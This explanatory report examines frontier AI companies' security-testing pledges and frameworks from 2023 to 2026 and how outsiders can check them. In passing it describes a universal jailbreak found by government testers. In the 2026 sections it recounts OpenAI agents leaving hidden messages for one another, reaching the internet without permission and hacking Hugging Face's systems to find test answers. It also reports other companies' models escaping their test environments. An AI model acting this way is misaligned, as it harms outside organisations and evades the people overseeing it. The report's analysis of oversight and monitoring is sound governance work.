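# Frontier AI developers' pledges on security testing and industry standards: what they specify and how they are checked

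## What does a pledge to improve security testing promise?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. Since 2023, these companies and others have publicly promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, to protect those models, and to agree on common standards. No law requires these promises, which are called pledges or voluntary commitments. The best known are the commitments that seven companies gave the White House in July 2023 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed in September 2026.

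Pledges to improve security testing usually use vague terms, so it can be hard to tell whether a company has kept one. "Security" covers several largely unrelated problems, and "red-teaming", the kind of testing central to these pledges, can mean half an hour of work or two weeks of it.

### Three meanings of security

One meaning of "security" here is robustness, or how well a model and its safeguards hold up when someone tries to make them fail. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful action, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output. An attacker may write a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should refuse. An attacker may also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or an email so that a model working for someone else follows them. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude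 Mythos in cyber attack tests* that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged.

A separate problem is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because whoever copies them has the model. A thief would avoid the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and could run the stolen model for an estimated half a cent or less per roughly 750 words of text, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation. Citing press reports on models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time.

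Containment means keeping a model under test from reaching real systems outside the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 several of its models broke out of an isolated test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the solutions to the test.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. AISI attacked GPT-5.5 through the safeguards for public use, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have slowed its researchers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model "without restrictions or monitoring", as RAND put it, however many requests the public product refuses. In the July test, OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters that block high-risk cyber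 activity in its products. However well those safeguards work in ordinary use, the test depended entirely on the isolation of its environment, which failed.

The same risk arises when outsiders test the model. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during cyber tests at AISI, which had deliberately left internet access on, and at Irregular, a testing company that had intended to keep its exercise offline. In RAND's view, a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download has no further reason to guard particular copies of that model. Such a developer can still be careful or careless about containment.

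### Red-teaming, step by step

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its failures before others do. By the 1960s, the US military used the term for exercises that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024), and the computer security field later adopted it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes the AI version in *What is red teaming?* as a loop in which testers probe a system, the developer applies fixes, and testers run the evaluation again. Written out in full, the loop has six steps: choosing a harm, defining failure, giving testers access and a budget, recording the results, fixing the problems, and retesting.

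Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on Microsoft's experience and advise testers to start from the damage a failure could do, then work back to the attacks that might cause it. Testers therefore need to ask what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model is more worrying when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories. The choice of harm also affects the result. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that in AISI's testing, jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A company that published only the biological figure would mislead readers, even though the figure was accurate.

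Testers need to know what counts as a failure by the model. In a 2023 biosecurity exercise that the Frontier Model Forum describes, Anthropic did not treat one alarming answer as sufficient, because a real attacker would need precise and reliable information across many subtasks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that some instructions did not state what would count as harmful, while others gave written criteria for each category of harm.

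They then tested whether the instructions given to attackers affect the results. They ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, changing the instructions but keeping the attacker and the attack method the same. Attackers that received examples of the harm tended to succeed more often, and those that received an explicit definition succeeded less often. The attackers were AI models, so human testers may respond differently. Even so, the experiment gives good reason to distrust a success rate that a company publishes without the attackers' instructions. Feffer and colleagues call such results "uninterpretable".

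*Access and budget.* Testing the finished product with every safeguard on shows whether it resists attack, while testing a version with reduced safeguards shows what the model could do if they failed. Anthropic took the second approach with its biology experts, giving them an interface without the monitoring on its public service and teaching them to jailbreak the model. Time budgets also vary, from thirty minutes to two weeks in the 2026 review. A team with thirty minutes would presumably have missed a jailbreak that took AISI six hours. In their earlier survey, Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time kept returning to harms that were easy to elicit, so harder ones may have gone untested.

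Outsiders depend on what the testers record and what the developer discloses. The 2024 survey examined six exercises, on systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found that the organisers of only three had published specific examples of harmful behaviour. The organisers of one of these released the full set of 38,961 attacks. Some organisers said their findings were too sensitive to share. That is a fair reason when the subject is national security, but it also gives organisers an easy way to avoid disclosure.

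Fixing the problems that red-teamers find is often another team's job. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the remedies. A company could therefore keep a promise to red-team without fixing any of the problems it finds.

*Retesting.* Developers need to have a repaired safeguard attacked again to find out whether the repair works. After AISI got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from verifying how well the final safeguards held. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and AISI had no comparable figure for the updated ones.

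A benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored test questions, can't replace any of this because it measures harms that somebody has already described. Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teams to look for unfamiliar ones.

Who does the attacking also matters. In internal red-teaming, the developer uses its own staff. More than 50 Microsoft specialists tested Bing Chat in weekly rounds and passed their results to the teams that built the fixes. In external red-teaming, the developer brings in outsiders. OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged 41 researchers and professionals in fields from chemistry to law. Insiders know the system and can keep testing it for months, while outsiders bring knowledge the company lacks and have less reason to go easy on it. External red-teaming is not necessarily independent of the developer, though. OpenAI chose the 41 experts and their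 fields, and summarised their results in its own system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.

Because so much is left to the organiser, Feffer and colleagues concluded in 2024 that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater". They granted that companies may be doing effective work privately, but objected that outsiders cannot tell from the public definitions.

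### Four kinds of promise

A pledge to improve security testing can promise activity, resources, disclosure or an outcome. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits the signatories to internal and external red-teaming, which is a promise of activity. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists "investments in AI cybersecurity safeguards" among the same commitments, which is a promise of resources. The signatories also promised disclosure, by agreeing to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. The 2026 Accord includes a promise of outcome. Under it, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

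| Kind of promise | In plain words | Evidence that the company kept it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | "We will test" | A record that the test took place | The test was short or easy, or nobody acted on it |
| Resources | "We will spend" | Accounts, staff numbers | The money bought no extra protection |
| Outcome | "The model will resist" | Attacks that fail under stated conditions | Someone later tries a different attack |
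| Disclosure | "We will publish" | The document itself | The results are bad and the company releases the model anyway |

The public cares about outcomes, but these are the hardest thing for a developer to promise honestly. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, even as the time its testers needed grew. A developer that promised complete resistance to bypasses would very likely break that promise. It can instead promise resistance up to a stated level, which someone has to set.

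### Six questions to put to a pledge

When Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score companies on the 2023 commitments for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they found no "decidable criteria" in the text for whether a company had done enough, so they broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. They recommend that future pledges specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. Readers can check whether a pledge does this by asking six questions.

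1. *Who is bound?* The White House put the same text to companies in very different businesses. Wang and colleagues point out that some of them had promised to guard model weights while largely not developing models at all.
2. *For which models?* In July 2023 the signatories limited the clauses about particular models to those more powerful overall than anything then on release. A new model just short of the best rival fell outside.
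3. *To do what?* The answer should identify one of the four kinds of promise and one of the three meanings of security.
4. *To what level?* For robustness this could be hours of skilled attack. For weights, RAND has defined five security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI, explains level 1 as defence against amateurs, level 3 as defence against organised cybercriminals or insiders, and level 5 as defence against a state that has made the company its priority target. He could only estimate where the leading companies stand, since none of this is public.
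5. *By when?* A company that promises continuing effort can never be late. The Accord's signatories later accepted dates, among them 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor, as CNA, in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, reported.
6. *Checked by whom?* Some of the 2023 commitments called for outside oversight, but PBS, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that they left out who would audit the technology. The Accord does provide for outside auditors, though Business Standard, in *US AI accord*, found neither a common auditor nor a single testing method in it.

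### A worked example

Suppose a fictional developer, Quillon AI, announces, "We will invest in red-teaming." Quillon has not said how much it will spend or by when, so one dollar would fulfil the pledge, and no critic could ever show that the spending was overdue.

Put through the six questions, the pledge might come out like this. The numbers are as invented as the company.

> From 1 March 2027, before Quillon AI releases any new model to the public, an outside laboratory that it has named in advance will spend 100 working hours attacking the final version, including its safeguards. Quillon AI will release the model only if the laboratory finds no jailbreak that obtains working help on at least 40 of 50 cyber-attack requests written by the laboratory. The laboratory will publish its methods and results within 30 days of each release.

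An outsider could now tell that Quillon had broken its pledge if Quillon released a model in April without a test, stopped the laboratory after 60 hours, released a model despite a jailbreak that worked on 43 of the 50 requests, or had produced no report by day 31. Quillon must also have the laboratory retest a model after any repair, because the pledge covers the "final version" and a repair produces a new version that the laboratory has not yet attacked.

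Quillon would have reasons to prefer the original wording. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, and a fixed test could become obsolete as attackers change their methods. The new wording also covers only jailbreaks for one kind of harm. Stolen weights and escapes during testing would each need their own sentence. A clean result would show only that one team failed to find a jailbreak in 100 hours. The laboratory would also have to keep its 50 requests secret from Quillon until the test was over, or Quillon's engineers could train the model to refuse those specific requests.

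## What did developers promise between 2023 and 2025?

Frontier developers made two main joint pledges, one to the US government in 2023 and one to the governments of the UK and South Korea in 2024. Many also wrote their own rules, called safety frameworks, for putting such pledges into practice. The joint pledges list many actions but set few required levels or deadlines. The companies' own rules are often more exact, but the companies can change them.

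### The White House commitments, clause by clause

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists seven companies that signed on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. By then there were two versions of the text, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) does not specify which one Apple signed.

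Both versions have eight clauses, four of which concern testing, standards and security. The other four cover labels for AI-generated content, public reports on models, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, but the text does not specify who decides when that has happened.

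*Red-teaming.* In the first clause the companies promise internal and external red-teaming, with help from independent experts, for every major public release within scope. They also promise "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- hacking ability
- what a model can do when connected to tools or physical systems
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

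Because of the list, a company that never examined whether its model could copy itself would struggle to claim it had kept the promise. But the clause sets no minimum time for this work and doesn't require the company to hold the model back, however bad the results are.

The clause also does not specify whether testing must come before release. The introduction to the July version describes testing before release as a duty, and the White House's September announcement says the companies will test their systems "before their release". The announcement also omits the limit on which models the pledge covers, so it makes the pledge sound stronger than it was.

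The companies promise to establish or join a forum where they can develop and adopt common standards for frontier safety. The White House text gives one existing example, a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, and mentions possible future standards for red-teaming. A company could meet this clause by joining a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, without adopting any particular standard. The clause also sets no deadline for the forum to finish a standard.

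The clause on unreleased weights is the most concrete of the four. Companies must limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment. The clause also sets a rough standard for the insider-threat programme, which should match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. A company that guards those secrets poorly could therefore guard its weights just as poorly and still comply. A fixed scale, such as RAND's five security levels, would have avoided this.

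*Rewards for reporting flaws.* Companies promise to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or to add their AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes. Unsafe behaviour by a model counts as a weakness, so the promise covers jailbreaks as well as ordinary software bugs. It sets no minimum reward or deadline for replying, and it does not require companies to fix the flaws reported.

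The clauses cover robustness and protection against the theft of model weights, two of the three meanings of security. None requires the third, containment, which failed in OpenAI's July 2026 test. The closest is the promise to examine self-copying and tool use, but a company could examine both in a badly isolated environment.

### Which models were in scope?

The July text's promises about particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of models released by then are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. It includes no method for measuring overall power.

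"Current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the clauses cover every later model stronger than GPT-4 and its contemporaries. If it means the time of each model's release, they cover only a model that beats everything else then available, and a developer whose new model is second best has no duty to red-team it. On either reading, the detailed rules on guarding weights exclude GPT-4 and Claude 2, because neither was more powerful than the frontier it belonged to. The promise to join a forum mentions no particular models, so the limit does not apply to it.

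The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, compares a new model with the same company's most advanced one. Suppose the industry's best model scores 80 and a smaller developer's best scores 60. If that developer builds a model that scores 70, the September wording covers it but the July wording does not. The change made sense for the second group of signatories, several of which were behind the leaders and might otherwise have promised very little. However, a company still had no duty under these clauses when it released a cheaper model slightly weaker than its own flagship. A signatory that had never produced a model had nothing to compare its first one with.

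The September text is weaker elsewhere. It makes the clauses on red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". A developer negotiates its own contracts, so it could in principle sign one that restricted what it shared. The five areas for red-teaming now apply only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the text does not specify who decides what is relevant. This limit is reasonable for an image generator, which has little need for a cyberattack test, but it also lets a company skip a test based on its own guess about the result.

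### The Seoul commitments

In November 2023, at the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park, four major developers made the narrower promise to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given AISI the agreed access. Because this promise involved a particular tester, a journalist could find out whether that tester had been given access.

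The next summit, in Seoul, produced a longer text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists all seven of the first White House signatories, Cohere and IBM from the second group, and seven newcomers: G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. All sixteen reaffirmed practices that closely follow the eight White House clauses, so similar promises now covered companies based in France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

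The new element was a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Each company sets thresholds, which are levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate protection, and explains how it chose them. It then assesses its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a model reaches a threshold, the company applies safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

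A threshold might be the ability to help someone with undergraduate science training make a biological weapon. A developer whose model had that ability would need to add filters, restrict access and protect the weights more securely. If testers could still get that help from the model, the developer would have to stop.

This comes much closer to promising an outcome than anything in the White House text. Whether it binds a company depends on who sets the threshold and who decides that a model has crossed it, and the company mainly does both. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and outsiders should be able to see what would count as a breach, since the thresholds are meant to be assessable. But the company may continue development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

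One reason to let companies set their own thresholds is the "evolving state of the science", which the signatories cite. A number fixed by governments in May 2024 might have measured the wrong thing a year later. But the same flexibility lets a company raise a threshold as its model approaches it. The text permits changes of approach if the company explains them publicly, so a developer could relax its own rules, publish its reasons and still comply with the pledge's wording.

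The Seoul text covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones. It therefore includes a model that only equals the best rival, which the July 2023 wording did not, but it still excludes one just behind. On checking, the signatories promise only to explain "how, if at all" they involve outsiders, so a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so.

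### Who published a framework?

The Seoul signatories did accept one deadline, to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the date as 10 February 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI had published their safety policies in 2023, before the Seoul summit. An early-2025 edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes documents from eight more of the original sixteen companies: Google, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The xAI document was a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no such policy. All four were still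 missing from the December 2025 edition, ten months after the deadline.

The UK government added further organisations to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. METR counts four later signatories in total, and a comparison of its list with the original sixteen shows that they are 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. Of these four, only Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks by December 2025.

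The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter standard. It found that most of the sixteen had not met every component of the promise, and named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). METR lists documents from Meta and xAI, evidently because it recorded whether a framework existed, whereas the Midas Project compared what the companies had done with everything they had promised.

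The frameworks differ considerably in content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, and eleven cover the security of weights. Nine set capability thresholds, while those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia do not. Four, from Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI, contain no conditions for halting a model's development, although all four companies had agreed at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. Meta's framework commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", wording that barely commits it to using them.

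A company can also have a framework without following it. The *Indicator* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, describes some companies' frameworks as substantially implemented, based partly on those companies' own survey answers. For other companies, the institute could not tell how far the frameworks had been implemented.

### How frameworks turn pledges into rules

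Safety frameworks are older than the Seoul pledge. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first in September of that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it described as one way of meeting its White House commitments. Those commitments include red-teaming in certain areas, and a framework can specify when testing happens, what result causes concern and what the company must do next.

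Under its first framework, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and autonomy. It rated each model with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below.

OpenAI promised in December 2023 to repeat its evaluations whenever "effective compute" more than doubled, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the efficiency of the method. For example, using 1.5 times the computing power and a method 1.5 times as efficient would raise effective compute by a factor of 2.25 and require new tests. Evaluators also had to test versions of the model specially trained for the misuse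 in question, with no safeguards, to measure the worst case OpenAI knew of. An outsider with access to the training records could check whether the company had complied. OpenAI also promised audits of the results by independent third parties, but its own advisory group would decide how often.

This rule no longer stands in its original form, because OpenAI replaced the document on 15 April 2025. In the introduction to the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to evaluate models within the framework's scope before deployment and during development, but does not repeat the doubling trigger. It explains that advances in reasoning can now unlock new abilities with less training than before, and that more frequent releases call for evaluations it can run at scale. That is a sensible reason to rely less on training as a trigger, but a promise to test "during development"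 is much harder for an outsider to check than a promise to test at each doubling.

The December 2023 framework also required OpenAI to harden its security by the time a model's risk before safeguards reached high in any of the four areas. This was meant to stop anyone from getting around the safeguards by stealing the model. Possible measures included restricting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in controlled environments. OpenAI's own security team would decide which measures were sufficient.

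The 2025 version keeps this rule in a revised form. A model that reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement must have security controls that meet a corresponding High standard. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

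The revision also left persuasion, which could have blocked a release under the first version, off its lists of capabilities to track or research. It replaced the rule that a model must score medium or below with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, praises the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is strong because two honest reviewers could disagree about whether OpenAI had sufficiently minimised a risk.

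Anthropic has also revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the October 2024 version, the original policy aimed at containment, which included stopping a model from copying itself out, while the new one dealt only with security. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The company made that promise less absolute in its 2026 rewrite.

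Parts of the framework pledge have since become law. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must describe how they set and assess thresholds, but the passage lets them choose the thresholds.

The table sets out the promises as first made. "Empty" marks a point on which the pledge specifies nothing.

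| Pledge | Action promised | Level required | Deadline | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, red-teaming (2023) | Test models internally and externally, with attention to five areas | **Empty** | Each major release; before or after not specified | **Empty** |
| White House, shared standards (2023) | Establish or join a forum for developing standards | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |
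| White House, unreleased weights (2023) | Limit access, detect insider threats, store weights securely | For insider threats, the company's own protection of its top trade secrets | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| White House, reports of flaws (2023) | Offer bounties, contests or prizes | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Seoul, limits on risk (2024) | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below a threshold | A threshold the company sets | When a model reaches the threshold | **Empty** |
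| Seoul, safety framework (2024) | Publish a framework for severe risks | Thresholds that someone can assess | The summit in France, 10 February 2025 | **Empty** |
| OpenAI, testing rule (December 2023) | Repeat evaluations as models grow | The worst case OpenAI knows of | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | Independent auditors, at intervals OpenAI chooses |
| OpenAI, security rule (December 2023) | Harden security against theft of the model | Whatever OpenAI's security team judges sufficient | By the time a model reaches high risk | OpenAI's security team |

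## What do the pledges of 2026 add?

The pledges of 2026 cover containment, which the joint pledges of 2023 and 2024 left out. They followed disclosures that models under test had reached other organisations' real systems. OpenAI published a list of repairs, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, and six companies signed the White House Accord and later accepted dates for it. OpenAI's promises about its own procedures are still the most exact of the year.

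### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI had weeks of warning before its models entered Hugging Face's systems in July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. In May, agents, which are copies of a model working through tasks with software tools, began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. When the service failed in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know that agents had been using it as a message board. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

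The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to analyse only the events of the incident from 7 to 13 July. That period did not include the warnings of May.

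Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta disclosed that a model had reached beyond its environment during a test.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It then restored more limited access and assessed each workload before letting it resume. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra or cyber testing, and said a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to better-protected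 systems. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs and tests to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards.

OpenAI set out its lasting measures in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it also published on 26 August. The plan covers securing research systems, monitoring models, training them against the behaviour seen in July, and handling incidents. Under the heading "Changes made", OpenAI lists both controls already in force and tools it was still building.

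| Measure | State on 26 August 2026, as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|
| Technical barriers between high-risk code and the internet, including indirect routes | In force |
| Two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk code | In force |
| Automated monitoring of training and tests with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | Required |
| A limited list of outside destinations that research systems can reach | Under way |
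| A tool to halt tests across the whole company | In development |
| Automatic shutdown when staff do not answer an alert | In development |
| Rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, and to whom | In development |
| Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models on its research systems | Early assessments under way |

The monitoring relies on chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that check the reasoning a model writes as it works, along with its actions, for signs of cheating or evasion. When a monitor finds something, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

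This is the most useful promise in the plan because it specifies what happens when nobody is sure what the agents have been doing. In early July, OpenAI restarted its tests before it understood this. Under the new rule, the same uncertainty should stop a test. An outsider with the alert records could compare the times of alerts and pauses, although OpenAI would still decide which alerts count as severe.

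The monitors are less certain to work. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it had already used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring of the behaviour involved, so this was an easier test than an unfamiliar escape would be. OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different. In preliminary experiments, it also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when run with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. That is reassuring for customers, but tests like the one in July often leave out some of those protections.

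OpenAI also promised to train models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. Its reason came from the July test, in which 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Rewarding a model for stopping safely therefore addresses a likely cause, but OpenAI promised only to expand such training and did not say how often a model must stop safely.

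The plan is vague about resources. OpenAI said it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment (the work of making models follow their developers' intentions) and was using significantly more computing power for monitoring. It did not say how many people or how much money was involved, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the effort.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model that OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company said that it needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. A test environment for such a model has to withstand the ability being tested. In an August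 statement quoted by Rep. Lieu's office, OpenAI said that it had already put "universal monitoring" in place wherever Astra acts as an agent, including in training and evaluation. This claim is easier to disprove than most, because a single unmonitored test would be enough.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. These are outside evaluators whose staff work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems, records and employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

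The 2023 pledges brought in outsiders mainly to test models. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This access could matter a good deal for containment. In May 2026, a tester with access only to OpenAI's public products could not have discovered the message board, but an evaluator inside the company might have heard about it from the team that had seen it.

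But an employee's access is an uncertain measure, because employees of the same company can see very different things. In July, the OpenAI leaders who handled the failed service did not know the significance of what their colleagues had noticed in May, and an evaluator with the same access as those leaders could have missed it. A firmer promise would name the records and teams that evaluators may reach and let them ask for more.

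Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. Altman's promise that OpenAI would match Anthropic has the same gaps, because Anthropic had not finished defining its own commitment. Tom's Guide adds that the companies keep considerable control over what outside evaluators see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

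### What would count as spending a billion dollars?

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. It is also discussing trials with non-profit evaluators, which would use their own funding.

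Unlike OpenAI's promises of staff and computing power, this promise has an amount and a period. It averages $200 million a year for each company. But "expects to invest" is closer to a forecast than a commitment, and without yearly amounts, neither company could be late before the fifth year.

The larger difficulty is that "AI safety" could cover many kinds of spending. Anthropic might count the wages of researchers it already employs, the computing power they use, or ordinary protection against hackers. Accenture might count the cost of training consultants to sell safety services to its clients. If Anthropic already spent $150 million a year on safety research (an invented figure), five years of the same spending would come to $750 million, and only $250 million of the promised billion would be new.

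The two companies could also count the same work twice. If Anthropic paid Accenture $50 million for an evaluation, Anthropic could record the fee as an investment in safety, and Accenture could do the same with the wages it paid out of that fee. To make the promise checkable, the companies would have to publish a list of what qualifies and what each spent on it in the year before the promise. They would then have to report their spending every year, excluding payments between them.

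Accenture's other business with Anthropic complicates its role as an evaluator. The two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would probably not meet.

### The White House Accord, layer by layer

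Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. The accord first makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, then sets out four "layers of controls and audits".

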